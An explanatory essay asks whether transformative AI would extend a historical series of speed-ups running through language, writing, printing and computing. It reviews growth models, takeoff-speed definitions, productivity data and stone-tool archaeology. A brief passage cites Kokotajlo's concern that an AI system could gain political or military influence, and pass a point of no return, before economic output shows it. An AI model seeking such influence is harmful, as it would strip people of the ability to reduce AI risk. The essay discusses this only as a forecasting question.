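# Would transformative AI continue an accelerating series of intellectual speed-ups?

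## The claim and what it would take to be true

Some writers see transformative AI as the next step in a long historical series that runs from language through writing and printing to computers. On this view, each step sped up intellectual and technological progress, and the speed-ups came closer together or grew larger over time. If they are right, the expectation that AI will greatly speed up progress rests partly on history and only partly on facts about AI itself.

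In this argument, a speed-up is a lasting rise in the *rate* of progress, not just in the level of knowledge. A country that acquires a great foreign library knows much more within a year, but if it then goes on learning at its old pace, its rate of progress has not risen. Many important inventions could also add to knowledge without lastingly speeding up progress.

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* entry notes that this definition is based on effects, whereas "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" are defined by what a system can do. However, one of Karnofsky's more detailed criteria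 does mention an ability, describing AI that can do everything human scientists do in developing another technology, without human help. The bar is far above what people usually mean when they call a product transformative, and Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it.

By definition, transformative AI would change the world a great deal. The open questions are whether the series of past speed-ups gives any reason to expect AI to become transformative, and whether the change would be of the same kind as the earlier ones.

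### Growth that speeds up

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year, and the doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at that rate. The doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the percentage, so a quantity growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, and one growing at 0.1% doubles in about 700. Growth is exponential when the rate stays fixed, which means every doubling takes equally long and the curve is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis. If the rate itself rises, the doublings get shorter and growth is super-exponential.

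Suppose the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next 500, the next 250, and so on. All the doublings together take

$$1000 + 500 + 250 + 125 + \dots = 2000 \text{ years.}$$

The tenth doubling ends with just under two years left, when the quantity is 1,024 times its starting size. Infinitely many more doublings fit into the remaining time, so the quantity passes every bound within 2,000 years. This is hyperbolic growth, and if $x_0$ is the starting size, the curve is $x(t) = x_0 \cdot 2000/(2000 - t)$. The growth rate is proportional to the quantity's current size, whereas in exponential growth the rate is constant.

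Nothing real becomes infinite, so the finite date is mostly a sign that the model must stop applying before then. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, imagines in The Roots of Progress' *Flywheels of progress* that some source of friction would leave progress "merely unfathomably fast". Acceleration also doesn't have to end in a finite date. If the doublings took 1,000 years, then 1,000/2, 1,000/3, 1,000/4 and so on, growth would speed up forever, but the total time would also grow without limit. Evidence that progress is accelerating is therefore often not evidence that it is heading for a singularity, which is a much stronger claim.

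### Three versions of the argument

In 1991 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad counted three revolutions in human thought and predicted a fourth. Speech let people state propositions, writing let them preserve propositions without the speaker being present, and print removed the need to copy them by hand. He expected the fourth to come from electronic networks, where scholars could post an idea and get replies from peers while still thinking about it. Harnad left out the typewriter, the photocopier and the telephone because he thought they changed only the quantity of communication, though he conceded that a purist might say the same of print.

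Speed doesn't rise steadily through Harnad's series. Handwriting is slower than talk and much less interactive, but it added permanence and reach. Academic journals in his day commonly took three to nine months to print a paper they had already accepted, and years passed before anyone responded to it. Networks would bring scholarly exchange back towards the speed of conversation, which he thought our brains evolved for. So the speed of human thought limits the speed-up in this version. His evidence is also about how people think and converse, and it bears only indirectly on how fast knowledge grew.

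The anthropologists Bentley and O'Brien (2012), in *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information*, take the ceiling away. They define a tipping point as a threshold at which a tiny disturbance changes a system qualitatively and irreversibly, and they find three in human culture:

- Language, which let people store information in one another's minds. They cite estimates of 100,000 to 200,000 years ago, while stressing that speech leaves no fossils.
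- Storage outside the brain, most visible in the cave art and ornaments that multiplied in western Europe about 45,000 years ago. Writing, mass media and the internet are later forms of the same thing.
- Technology that accumulates and manipulates information outside humans, including AI, so that people stop being the bottleneck in the growth of knowledge.

The driver in the middle case, they argue, was the number of connected people and not a change in the brain. A larger local population has more inventors and more people to copy them, and it is less likely to lose a skill when its few practitioners die. That is a definite mechanism, and one that archaeologists can test. Their direct evidence for acceleration is thinner. They repeat a claim that more technological change occurred in the last decade than in all of earlier history, but any quantity that doubles every ten years does that in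 every decade, with no acceleration whatever. (The same sentence has more people alive today than have ever lived before, which is wrong by a factor of more than ten.)

Writers also disagree about which changes belong in the series. Harnad counts writing and print as separate revolutions. Bentley and O'Brien treat writing as part of a change that began with cave paintings, and they mention the printing press chiefly because it led sixteenth-century scholars to complain of too many books. The dates differ too. Harnad put the origin of writing tens of thousands of years ago, whereas Bentley and O'Brien place it in Mesopotamia in the fourth millennium BC. Anyone who wants to show that the gaps shrink has to settle first which changes count and when they happened.

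Of the three versions, Crawford's focuses most on economics. In a 2025 chapter of his *Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, published on The Roots of Progress, he argues that progress improves the means of progress. He lists investment, science and technology, industrial infrastructure, communication and computation, market size, and institutions, and describes how each strengthens the others. Wealth pays for research, research raises productivity, and better instruments improve science.

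Crawford distinguishes between progress that builds on itself and progress that accelerates. A savings account builds on itself, but at a constant interest rate it grows only exponentially. Super-exponential growth needs the interest rate to rise as the account gets bigger. He claims that this happens with progress over the long run, because a larger and richer economy has better tools for making further improvements.

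His main example is the threshing machine, which breaks open harvested wheat to free the grain. Water mills had ground flour since antiquity, and by the Middle Ages they also sawed timber and pumped bellows, so it was not hard to think of a machine for threshing. English royal documents mention one in 1636, but working machines arrived only in the late 1700s and became common around the middle of the 1800s. Threshing takes some delicacy, and early machines bruised the grain or broke. An inventor in the 1300s would have had a much harder time, with no machine tools, newspapers to advertise in, investors or patent office, and with expensive metal, bad roads and labourers ready to smash the machine. By the early 1800s, machine shops that had first made steam engines could produce the parts, and railways later carried the finished machines to farms. Crawford thinks a gap like this could last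 a few years at most today.

The threshing example is persuasive about why inventions wait for other inventions. It is weaker evidence of acceleration, because one late machine doesn't show whether waiting times fell in general. Crawford's account also weakens the link between acceleration and language, writing, printing and computing. Communication and computation are together one of his six drivers, and the lack of printed books is one of a dozen obstacles in the threshing story. If he is right, progress may well have accelerated for thousands of years without these technologies being the main reason.

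### The long takeoff, and takeoffs that begin with AI

In discussions of AI, "takeoff" usually means the period in which AI moves the world to much faster progress. But if the historical series is real, there is a case for a "long takeoff" reading, in which takeoff began with modern human cognition and language, tens of thousands of years ago or more, and AI is its latest stage. Bentley and O'Brien come close to this when they call today's information technology "simply a waypoint in a long process", which they trace back over a million years. In *Flywheels of progress*, Crawford likewise suspects that growth may have sped up with behaviourally modern humans more than 50,000 years ago, then again with farming and with industry, each shift taking less time to arrive than the last.

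This reading is attractive because it offers a reply to the standard objection that growth of 20% or 30% a year is absurd. Today's 3% would have sounded just as absurd to a farming society whose output rose by a fraction of a percent a year, and that society's pace would have astonished foragers, whose rate Crawford puts below a hundredth of a percent. As he says, "Unprecedented growth rates may turn out to be the entirely precedented future." Someone who accepts the long takeoff needs no special theory of AI to expect another large rise, only a reason to think that the process has not ended.

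Most of the AI literature measures from a much later starting point. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. As AI Impacts, a research group, summarises his categories, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano preferred a test that avoids the word "intelligence". By his definition, which AI Impacts reproduces, takeoff is slow if world economic output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling starts. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. The four-year interval has to end first because any four years containing the one-year doubling would otherwise trivially satisfy the test.

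"Slow" is a misleading word for this, because doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy has lately needed more than 20 years to double. The definition rules out a jump from roughly normal growth to a doubling within a single year. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) contrasts a continuous acceleration across the economy with a breakthrough inside a small group. Christiano calls the second a fast takeoff and thinks it less likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a fast takeoff and is the best-known defender of that view.

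The long takeoff is compatible with Christiano's slow takeoff. On the hyperbolic curve with doublings of 1,000, 500 and 250 years, the four-year doubling runs from eight years before the end to four years before it, and the one-year doubling starts two years before the end. A world that stayed on that curve would therefore pass Christiano's test, and a fast takeoff would depart from the historical pattern. But passing the test wouldn't show that earlier growth had followed the curve, because AI could produce a four-year doubling and then a one-year doubling even if nothing before the Industrial Revolution had ever raised the growth rate.

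Recent writers often use other measures. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, asks how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, would fit into one calendar year once AI can do all of scientists' intellectual work. On the fast view she describes, AI that improves AI becomes vastly superhuman within months, and centuries of technological progress follow in months or even days. On the slow view, this loop of improvement also has to include factories and robots, and it takes years. Both views cover only speed-ups from AI, so either could be true even if language and printing had not sped anything up.

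### Four claims that can fail separately

The argument from history is really a chain of four claims.

1. **Each advance raised the pace.** Language, writing, printing and computing must each have produced a lasting rise in the rate of progress. A large one-off gain in the level won't do.
2. **The rises form an accelerating pattern.** The gaps between them shrink, or the rises get larger. This does not follow from the first claim. If the growth rate had tripled once every 10,000 years, growth would be super-exponential and yet the speed-ups would be evenly spaced and equally strong.
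3. **A common cause links them.** Without one, the pattern could be four unrelated pieces of luck, and it would give little reason to expect a fifth.
4. **AI shares that cause.** This depends heavily on what the cause is.

The three versions differ on the last two claims. Harnad attributes the speed-ups to better media for exchange between human minds. AI that does the thinking itself is not obviously a medium, so it might not belong in his series, however powerful it became. Bentley and O'Brien explicitly include AI, but their best-supported mechanism is the number of connected people, and applying it to AI requires a further argument that AI systems count as extra people in the relevant sense. Crawford's account includes nearly anything that helps research or industry. AI easily qualifies, but so do railways and venture capital, so we can infer little from AI's inclusion about how large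 the next speed-up will be.

The argument needs all four claims to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. For illustration, someone who gave each claim a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give the whole argument about 24%. AI could be just as important even if the argument fails. A person might reject the claim about printing and still expect AI to transform research because of what AI systems can do, though they could no longer cite history as a reason.

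### Three rival readings

The simplest rival view is that growth is constant. This can't be true of all history. Crawford quotes a calculation by the economist Paul Romer, which starts from an income of $40,000 per person in the year 2000. If income had grown 2% a year for the previous 1,000 years, people in the year 1000 would have lived on a hundredth of a cent a year, so growth must have been slower at some point. Constant growth is much harder to dismiss as an account of the last two centuries. On this view, new technologies keep growth going without raising the rate, and Crawford's own chart of British output over 200 years is close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis, with no obvious upward bend when computers arrive.

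On this reading, AI would continue the existing growth trend. Cotra describes people who expect it to sustain growth of about 2% a year in the leading economies, or perhaps to add half a percentage point. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar position in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which classes AI with electricity and the internet. They count those technologies as transformative in the everyday sense of the word, so their view allows for very large effects on how people live.

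Another rival view is that growth jumped only once, with industrialisation. It was very slow before then and has been fast and roughly steady since, and writing and printing barely changed the rate. Romer's arithmetic shows that the rate rose, but it is as consistent with one rise as with five. Equitable Growth's *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* states the idea in its title, borrowing a line from the statistician Cosma Shalizi to say that humanity has already crossed the great divide. AI might still cause a second jump, but one earlier jump would give no basis for predicting when, and little for predicting how large it would be.

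Crawford objects that progress was under way long before the Industrial Revolution. English farming improved at least a century earlier, London was growing noticeably by the mid-1500s, and European science was well under way by 1600. He also argues that income per person hides earlier progress, because before the modern era extra food mostly increased the population rather than raising incomes. These are good reasons to doubt that everything began around 1800. They are weaker evidence for a series of speed-ups reaching back to the origin of language, since a single transition that took three centuries would also show early progress.

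The last rival view is that progress fades. The modern era may have been a windfall, after which growth returns to its normal slow rate. Or growth may follow an S-curve, which looks exponential early on and then flattens. Bentley and O'Brien accept that every exponential change levels off eventually, but they leave open when this one will. They point out that the standard S-curve model doesn't help, because it describes how people adopt an existing invention, not how often they make new ones. They also see nothing in the archaeological record that would have let anyone at an earlier stage predict the next one, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the theory for forecasting.

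If progress is fading, doubling times should lengthen, and AI would bring at most a temporary reversal. Some of the sceptics Cotra describes think that research would have stagnated without AI and that AI will only keep it at its old pace. If they are right, growth would look constant even though AI was contributing a great deal, so a constant growth rate over the next decade would not be enough to show which of these readings was right.

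## Choosing a measure of intellectual progress

Knowledge has no natural unit, so testing whether progress has sped up means measuring something else. Economists mostly use total output, output per person or productivity. Other writers count discoveries or estimate how much progress each researcher produces. The choice matters because some of these measures show thousands of years of acceleration, while others show none or even a decline.

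### Total output and the Malthusian trap

Before industrialization, the size of a country's population was itself evidence about its technology, because of what economists call the Malthusian trap. Total output in that period is therefore a better stand-in for knowledge than it looks, even though a country could double its output just by having twice as many people.

Suppose the farmers of a region get a better plough. Harvests rise, families eat better, and more of their children survive. The amount of land stays the same, so each extra worker adds less food than the one before, and food per person falls again. Population stops growing once people are about as poor as they were at the start, so the plough's lasting effect is a larger population.

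A toy version makes the measurement problem clearer. Let output be $Y = A\sqrt{L}$, where $A$ is technology, $L$ is the number of people and land is fixed. Output per person is $A/\sqrt{L}$. If births and deaths always push this back to a subsistence level $c$, then

$$L = (A/c)^2.$$

Doubling technology quadruples both population and total output but leaves income per person unchanged, so someone who looked only at income per person would see no progress. The square root is only for illustration. With any fixed exponent of this kind, population's growth rate is a constant multiple of technology's, so a lasting acceleration in one implies an acceleration in the other.

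DeLong's world estimates in *The Reality of Economic Growth* fit this description. Between 5000 BC and AD 1500, population rose from 5 million to 425 million, or 85-fold, while output per person rose from $130 to $175. Figures for such early periods are rough, and many assume the trap. For example, the economic series in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) begins in 10,000 BC with 4 million people multiplied by an assumed subsistence income of $400. The early part of such a series is basically a population series expressed in dollars, so it can't be evidence that incomes were flat.

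Population can change for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. People who settle empty land multiply without learning much, and a plague cuts output while leaving most techniques intact. The link between technology and population has also broken down since industrialisation, because people in richer countries have fewer children. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) reports that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while output per person grew at a steady 1.7% or so. Growth in total output, which is roughly the sum of the two, therefore slowed from about 4.6% a year to 2.4%, even though growth in output per person didn't slow.

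Scholars also disagree about how complete the trap was. Morris (2022) notes in *Prosperity in the Very Long Run* that Malthus distinguished food from manufactured goods, which people could keep accumulating. Skeletons suggest that diets and health were typically no better in AD 1500 than in 4000 BC, but Morris estimates from excavated houses that prosperity in manufactured goods roughly tripled.

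Morris prefers to measure the energy that each person captures from the environment, in whichever region captured most. His estimates go back to 14,000 BC and show growth speeding up after the arrival of plough farming, again after the first governments, and then much more with intercontinental trade and fossil fuels. Energy capture also fell for long periods, and no society regained the Roman level until Song China did in about 1100. This is decent evidence that living standards changed before 1800. But the measure misses knowledge that saves energy, so a lamp that gives the same light for a tenth of the energy would count as a step backwards.

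### Romer's backward calculation

Output per person removes the direct effect of population size, but even this measure must once have grown more slowly than it does now. The backward projection that Crawford quotes comes from Romer's *Speeding-up and Missed Opportunities*. Taking $40,000 back 1,000 years at 2% growth gives, in dollars,

$$\frac{40{,}000}{1.02^{1000}} \approx \frac{40{,}000}{398{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0001.$$

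If the growth rate had been falling towards 2%, earlier growth would have been faster, and this impossible income would be even smaller. In the data Romer uses, which cover the United States and 12 Western European countries, income per person rose about 64-fold over the millennium, an average of roughly 0.4% a year.

Romer remarks that this logic no doubt influenced how the economic historian Angus Maddison projected incomes backwards, so Maddison's early figures are not fully independent support for the calculation. But the calculation hardly depends on them, because it assumes only that there is an income below which people starve.

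If that subsistence floor is $400 to $500 a year, 2% annual growth turns it into $40,000 in 220 to 230 years, so steady growth at the modern rate can't have begun much before 1770. We can infer very little from this about language, writing or printing, because incomes could have stayed near subsistence whether technology was improving steadily, speeding up or barely moving.

Output per person since industrialisation provides little evidence of continuing acceleration. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), puts growth in the leading economies at about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of a rise and perhaps a recent slowdown. The underlying rate may be lower. The growth economist Charles Jones argues that US growth has exceeded its long-run rate for more than 50 years because of rising education, better allocation of resources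 and a growing share of effort going into research. Education can't rise forever, so he thinks growth at the frontier could slow markedly.

### Equal amounts or equal percentages

Some of the growth in output per person comes from extra machinery and not from better ideas. Total factor productivity is meant to separate the two. In the usual formula,

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha},$$

Economists estimate productivity as $A$ in the equation $Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$, where $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour and $\alpha$ is about 0.3. They measure output, capital and labour, and treat whatever is left over as productivity. This captures any idea that helps an economy get more from its inputs, whether or not anyone patented it. But it also includes measurement errors and gains from moving workers to better jobs, and it misses discoveries that have not yet affected production.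 The main long series starts only in 1890, so it can't be used to test anything earlier directly.

Growth models usually assume that $A$ rises by a steady percentage. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, found that it rises by a steady *amount*. With US productivity set to 1 in 1947, it has gone up by about 0.0245 each year, and equal additions to a growing total are a shrinking percentage of it:

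| Year | Productivity if 0.0245 is added each year | Growth rate that year | Productivity if it grows 2.45% each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.00 | 2.45% | 1.00 |
| 1967 | 1.49 | 1.64% | 1.62 |
| 1987 | 1.98 | 1.24% | 2.63 |
| 2007 | 2.47 | 0.99% | 4.27 |

Steady-percentage and steady-amount growth are hard to tell apart over a couple of decades, so Philippon fitted a model of each to US data for 1947–1983 and used them to predict 1984–2019. The two models fitted the earlier period about equally well, but the steady-percentage model badly overshot the later one, while the steady-amount model stayed close to what happened. On this view, productivity was never growing exponentially, so its slowdown is not a puzzle. Across 23 countries, the steady-percentage model's ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger than the steady-amount model's.

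Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, ran a more formal test on US data for 1890–2022. They scored each model by the probability it had assigned, ten years ahead, to the productivity level that occurred. They started with a 90% weight on the percentage model. The evidence was inconclusive until about 1970, but the weight then shifted to the additive model and ended close to 100%. The result was the same for most of the 23 countries, and for Taiwan and South Korea during their years of "miracle growth". Ireland was an exception, and China was ambiguous because its productivity took off around 1980. Jones and his co-authors don't claim that the line is exactly straight, and accept that an upward curve gentler than an exponential could also fit.

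Incomes can still curve upwards in this model, with larger dollar gains each year even as the percentage growth rate falls towards zero. This is because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to install more capital per worker. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a doubling of productivity eventually raises output per hour about 2.7-fold.

This is evidence against accelerating percentage growth in modern productivity. It is weaker evidence against occasional speed-ups, because the yearly addition has jumped. With US productivity set to 1 in 1890, Jones and colleagues estimate that it gained about 0.02 a year until the 1930s and about 0.07 a year by 1950. For earlier periods, Philippon used British output per person and found one upward break between 1650 and 1700 and another around 1830. History then looks like a few straight lines, each steeper than the last. Each break could count as a speed-up, but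 the breaks don't match the usual list very well. Philippon connects the one around 1930 with electricity, and he finds no later break in the US series that would correspond to computers.

### Counting discoveries

Counting discoveries seems more direct than inferring knowledge from the economy, and it can include science that nobody sells, but it requires deciding what counts as a discovery. *Science is getting harder* describes substantial growth in the number of scientists and publications, along with several indicators that suggest progress is getting harder. For major advances, however, Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* reports fewer approvals of blockbuster drugs and a number of breakthrough patents well below its peak. Career incentives and patent law also affect the number of papers and patents, so a rise in either could come from scientists dividing the same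 work into more papers or patents.

For a single technology, physical performance can be a better guide. Archaeologists can measure, for example, how much cutting edge a toolmaker got from a given weight of stone. According to The Roots of Progress, this rose from about 10 millimetres per gram with some of the oldest techniques to 25 with some of the most advanced, over roughly three million years. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, so it grows by the same factor in under three. But the comparison depends on which technologies are chosen, and chips are among the fastest-improving products in history.

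### How much each researcher adds

Chips also provide the best-known evidence that progress is getting harder. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a working paper that became a 2020 article in the *American Economic Review*, split growth into two parts:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}.$$

For semiconductors, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes a constant growth rate of 35% a year, equivalent to doubling every two years. It estimates the number of researchers by adding up the research spending of about 40 chip companies and equipment makers and dividing the total by the wages of highly educated workers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. Other ways of deciding which spending counts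 give declines of between 8-fold and 26-fold.

Elsewhere, too, a constant amount of research does not produce constant percentage progress. Research productivity for crop yields fell about 5% a year. For the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, since the economy's productivity growth fell by less than half. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, found considerable agreement about these data despite the heated debate over them.

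Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a given proportion, and they say that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why proportional growth should be the benchmark. In the chip example, the choice of benchmark determines whether research productivity rose or fell. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors by about three million, and the yearly addition grows by the same factor. With 18 times as many researchers, the number of transistors added per researcher rose over 150,000-fold, even though percentage growth per researcher fell 18-fold.

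However, if economy-wide US productivity has risen by roughly equal amounts since the 1930s or 1940s while research effort has grown more than tenfold, each researcher now adds much less in absolute as well as percentage terms.

None of this directly settles whether progress is speeding up, because the number of researchers has been rising too. If research productivity halves while the number of researchers triples, growth is 50% faster. Roodman makes this point about the long run, and calls the conflict with Bloom's findings "somewhat more apparent than real". In his model, leaving aside a small rate at which technology is lost, technology improves according to

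$$\frac{dA}{dt} = s\,A^{\phi}\,Y,$$

where $Y$ is total output, $s$ sets how much of it goes into research, and $\phi$ describes how past progress affects further progress. With $\phi = -3$, doubling the level of technology cuts the gain from each unit of research spending to an eighth. A richer economy can spend more, however, and with Roodman's illustrative numbers a stagnant economy is unstable and prone to explosive growth as long as $\phi$ is above $-9$. Adapting Bloom's method to his own setup, he gets about $-3$ for the United States, which is well inside the explosive range.

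The logic is right, but the comfortable margin comes from an assumption about people. In Roodman's example, extra output produces extra population, as it did in the Malthusian era. Treating population growth as independent of output, his own stability condition moves the threshold to roughly $-1.5$, and an economy at $-3$ no longer has to explode. Fertility has halved worldwide since the early 1950s while output has soared, so the second case is probably closer to the present. That could be part of why growth per person accelerated over the very long run and then levelled off. (It is also one reason AI might matter here, since a bigger economy can build more computers even if it doesn't raise more children.)

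### When output arrives late

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo instead objects that output can lag behind the changes people care about. He is mainly concerned with a "point of no return", when humanity loses most of its ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI could cause both this and faster economic growth, but he sees no reason to expect them at the same time. To raise world output, companies have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors. An AI system that was too expensive for most jobs could gain political or military influence well before any of that was finished.

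Kokotajlo's historical example is European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, yet world output seemed to be on the same path as in antiquity and did not pick up much until around 1850. One critic replied that signs of the acceleration were visible earlier in Britain. Its population grew about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, already fast by historical standards, and 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700. Kokotajlo agreed that the most advanced countries are a better gauge than the world as a whole, and that the example was weaker support than he had thought. He still held that a change could show up in output years late.

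A similar lag could affect the older speed-ups. If printing made scholars learn faster in 1500, output might not have shown it for centuries, so flat output at the time is only weak evidence against such an effect. But someone who allows a lag of any length can credit almost any later growth to almost any earlier invention, which makes the claim that printing sped up intellectual progress nearly impossible to refute.

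| Measure | Period | Does it show acceleration? |
|---|---|---|
| Total world output | 10,000 BC to the mid-twentieth century | Yes, overall, though with long slow stretches |
| Total world output | Since about 1970 | No clear further rise in the growth rate |
| World output per person | 5000 BC to 1500 | Hardly any growth, so no clear acceleration |
| World output per person | 1500 to 2000 | Yes, from perhaps 0.15% a year before 1800 to about 2% in the twentieth century |
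| Output per person in the leading economies | US since 1820; frontier since 1900 | No, roughly steady at around 2% a year |
| Energy captured per person, leading region | 14,000 BC to 2000 | Yes, with reversals lasting centuries |
| US total factor productivity | 1890 to 2022 | One rise around 1930; since the 1970s the percentage rate has trended down |
| Papers published | Recent decades | The number has risen substantially, which need not mean faster progress |
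| Major drugs and breakthrough patents | Recent decades | No, both are down |
| US research productivity | 1930s to 2000s | No, it fell about 41-fold |

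## Checking the early speed-ups: modern cognition, language and writing

The economic measures don't go back far enough to cover the oldest advances. Roodman's output series starts in 10,000 BC and Morris's energy estimates in 14,000 BC, and by then people had been making complex tools for tens of thousands of years. The evidence from earlier periods is mostly stone, with some bone, beads and pigment. To show that an early advance was a speed-up, we need to know when it happened, what it changed, and whether change sped up afterwards and stayed faster.

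### When modern behaviour began

Supporters of the "human revolution" model hold that modern behaviour appeared suddenly 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, at nearly the same time across Africa, Europe and Asia. They attribute this to a cognitive advance, perhaps involving a reorganised brain and the beginning of language. *Regional patterns of diachronic technological change in the Howiesons Poort* describes the archaeologist Richard Klein's version, in which the cause was a favourable genetic mutation affecting the brain. According to Stanford Magazine's *Suddenly Smarter*, most of the dozen or so experts on the question preferred cultural, social or demographic explanations to Klein's. A few denied that there had been a leap, noting that the brain had reached its full size at least 130,000 years ago.

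The African evidence fits Klein's account badly, though the account would suit the sequence very well because it has a date, a cause and a sharp contrast between before and after. McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, pointed out that many of the supposed novelties, including blades, bone tools, long-distance trade, pigment and decoration, appear in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier. They turn up at sites far apart in space and time, rather than together as we would expect from a revolution. McBrearty and Brooks concluded that Africans assembled modern behaviour gradually and later took it to other continents. This would also explain why the change looks so abrupt in Europe, since people would have arrived there with habits that had already formed elsewhere.

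Later work has moved further from the idea of a revolution, but has not replaced it with steady progress. *Stabilization of cultural innovations depends on population density* describes the idea of a sudden mutation as no longer accepted. Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reviewed Africa region by region and found no threshold at which a complete modern "package" appears. They also rejected a gradual, continent-wide build-up, because innovations came and went at different times in different places, with long periods of no accumulation.

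*Farewell to Behavioural Modernity?*, a more recent review by Sterelny and Hiscock (2025), does find that the pace of innovation changed. The African Middle Stone Age lasted from about 300,000 to 30,000 years ago. Its basic techniques spread early and widely. Toolmakers shaped a stone so that one strike would detach a flake of roughly predictable form, and they fixed stone blades and points to handles. Many other innovations came between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago and stayed regional. Innovation became faster after about 100,000 years ago, but local traditions still disappeared after a few thousand years. For example, people at one southern African site made ostrich-egg flasks and heat-treated stone in a distinctive way from about 90,000 to 80,000 years ago, after which the site looks much like others in the area. So there is decent evidence that people invented things more often, but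 weaker evidence that they kept their inventions.

Language is harder still to date. *The mystery of language evolution* argues that even quite complex stone tools, controlled fire and burials are not evidence about grammar, and that the pattern of innovation is a better clue to how early humans thought. Refinements came sporadically for most of the last 2.5 million years, and continual improvement appears only very recently. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* dates the start of additive change to about 100,000 years ago. Before then, technologies stayed the same for hundreds of thousands of years at a time. This may well be the right way to look for language, but if researchers date language by when innovation sped up, they can't then use the timing as evidence that language caused the speed-up.

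### What the stone tools measure

The longest measured record is of stone tool complexity. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps needed to make different tools. They wanted to find out when people began to depend on cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that builds up over generations until no individual could invent it alone. Their sample covered 62 ways of making tools at 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology*. As a baseline, they used tools made by other primates, by inexperienced modern people and by random flaking. These took one to six steps, according to Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024).

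Until 1.8 million years ago, toolmakers used two to four steps, which a beginner could easily manage. Between then and about 600,000 years ago they used four to seven, and afterwards five to 18. (Scientific American mentions a blade made in Finland about 10,000 years ago that took 19.) The maximum rose from four to seven over 1.2 million years, then from seven to 18 in half that time. In percentage terms, the later growth was more than three times as fast.

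This is some of the best evidence for an early speed-up, but it doesn't match any of the advances in the usual list. Six hundred thousand years ago is long before *Homo sapiens*, and possibly before Neanderthals and modern humans had separated. The last period is also very long and includes the Finnish blade, so much of the increase could have come in the last 100,000 years, or even the last 20,000. The most complex tool in a sample also tends to be more complex when the sample is bigger. Older sites are less likely to survive, which would make early tools look simpler than they were.

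The 600,000-year figure is best read as a latest date. Sterelny and Hiscock argue that people accumulated knowledge much earlier, because they had left Africa by perhaps 2 million years ago and had to learn the plants, animals and dangers of places their ancestors had never seen. They also think no sharp threshold separated species that could build on earlier knowledge from those that couldn't. The number of steps is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. The prepared stones of the Middle Stone Age took more planning than a hand axe, but they made mistakes easier to correct.

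*Identifying Major Transitions in the Evolution of Lithic Cutting Edge Production Rates* (Muller and Clarkson, 2016) measured efficiency instead. One expert and one intermediate knapper worked 44 pieces of Texan flint, most of them about 700 grams, using eight ancient techniques. Muller and Clarkson photographed every flake longer than two centimetres and traced its usable edge by computer. The 5,930 flakes had 614 metres of cutting edge in total.

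| Period in which the techniques first appear | Techniques | Average cutting edge per gram |
|---|---|---|
| Oldowan, from about 2.6 million years ago | Striking on an anvil, striking from any suitable side, disc-shaped cores | 16.1 mm |
| Middle Palaeolithic | Small two-sided points, prepared cores, early blades | 21.2 mm |
| Upper Palaeolithic and later | Blades made with a punch, blades made by pressure | 24.2 mm |

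The rise from the Oldowan to the Middle Palaeolithic is statistically significant, and both Neanderthals and early *Homo sapiens* used the Middle Palaeolithic techniques. The rise to the Upper Palaeolithic, when the revolution was supposed to have happened, is not significant. The Upper Palaeolithic group has only six pieces of flint, so a real gain could easily have gone undetected. However, the expert made all six, and when Muller and Clarkson compared only the expert's blades, the older and newer methods were about equally efficient. That makes a large undetected gain less likely.

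Modern replicas can measure what a technique could achieve, but not what ancient people did with it. *Delayed increase in stone tool cutting-edge productivity at the Middle-Upper Paleolithic transition* used eight collections of ancient tools from the eastern Mediterranean. Cutting-edge productivity rose a lot there, but only when toolmakers began producing very small blades, after the conventional start of the Upper Palaeolithic. So the improvement in that region may have been real but not the sudden change that Klein's account needs.

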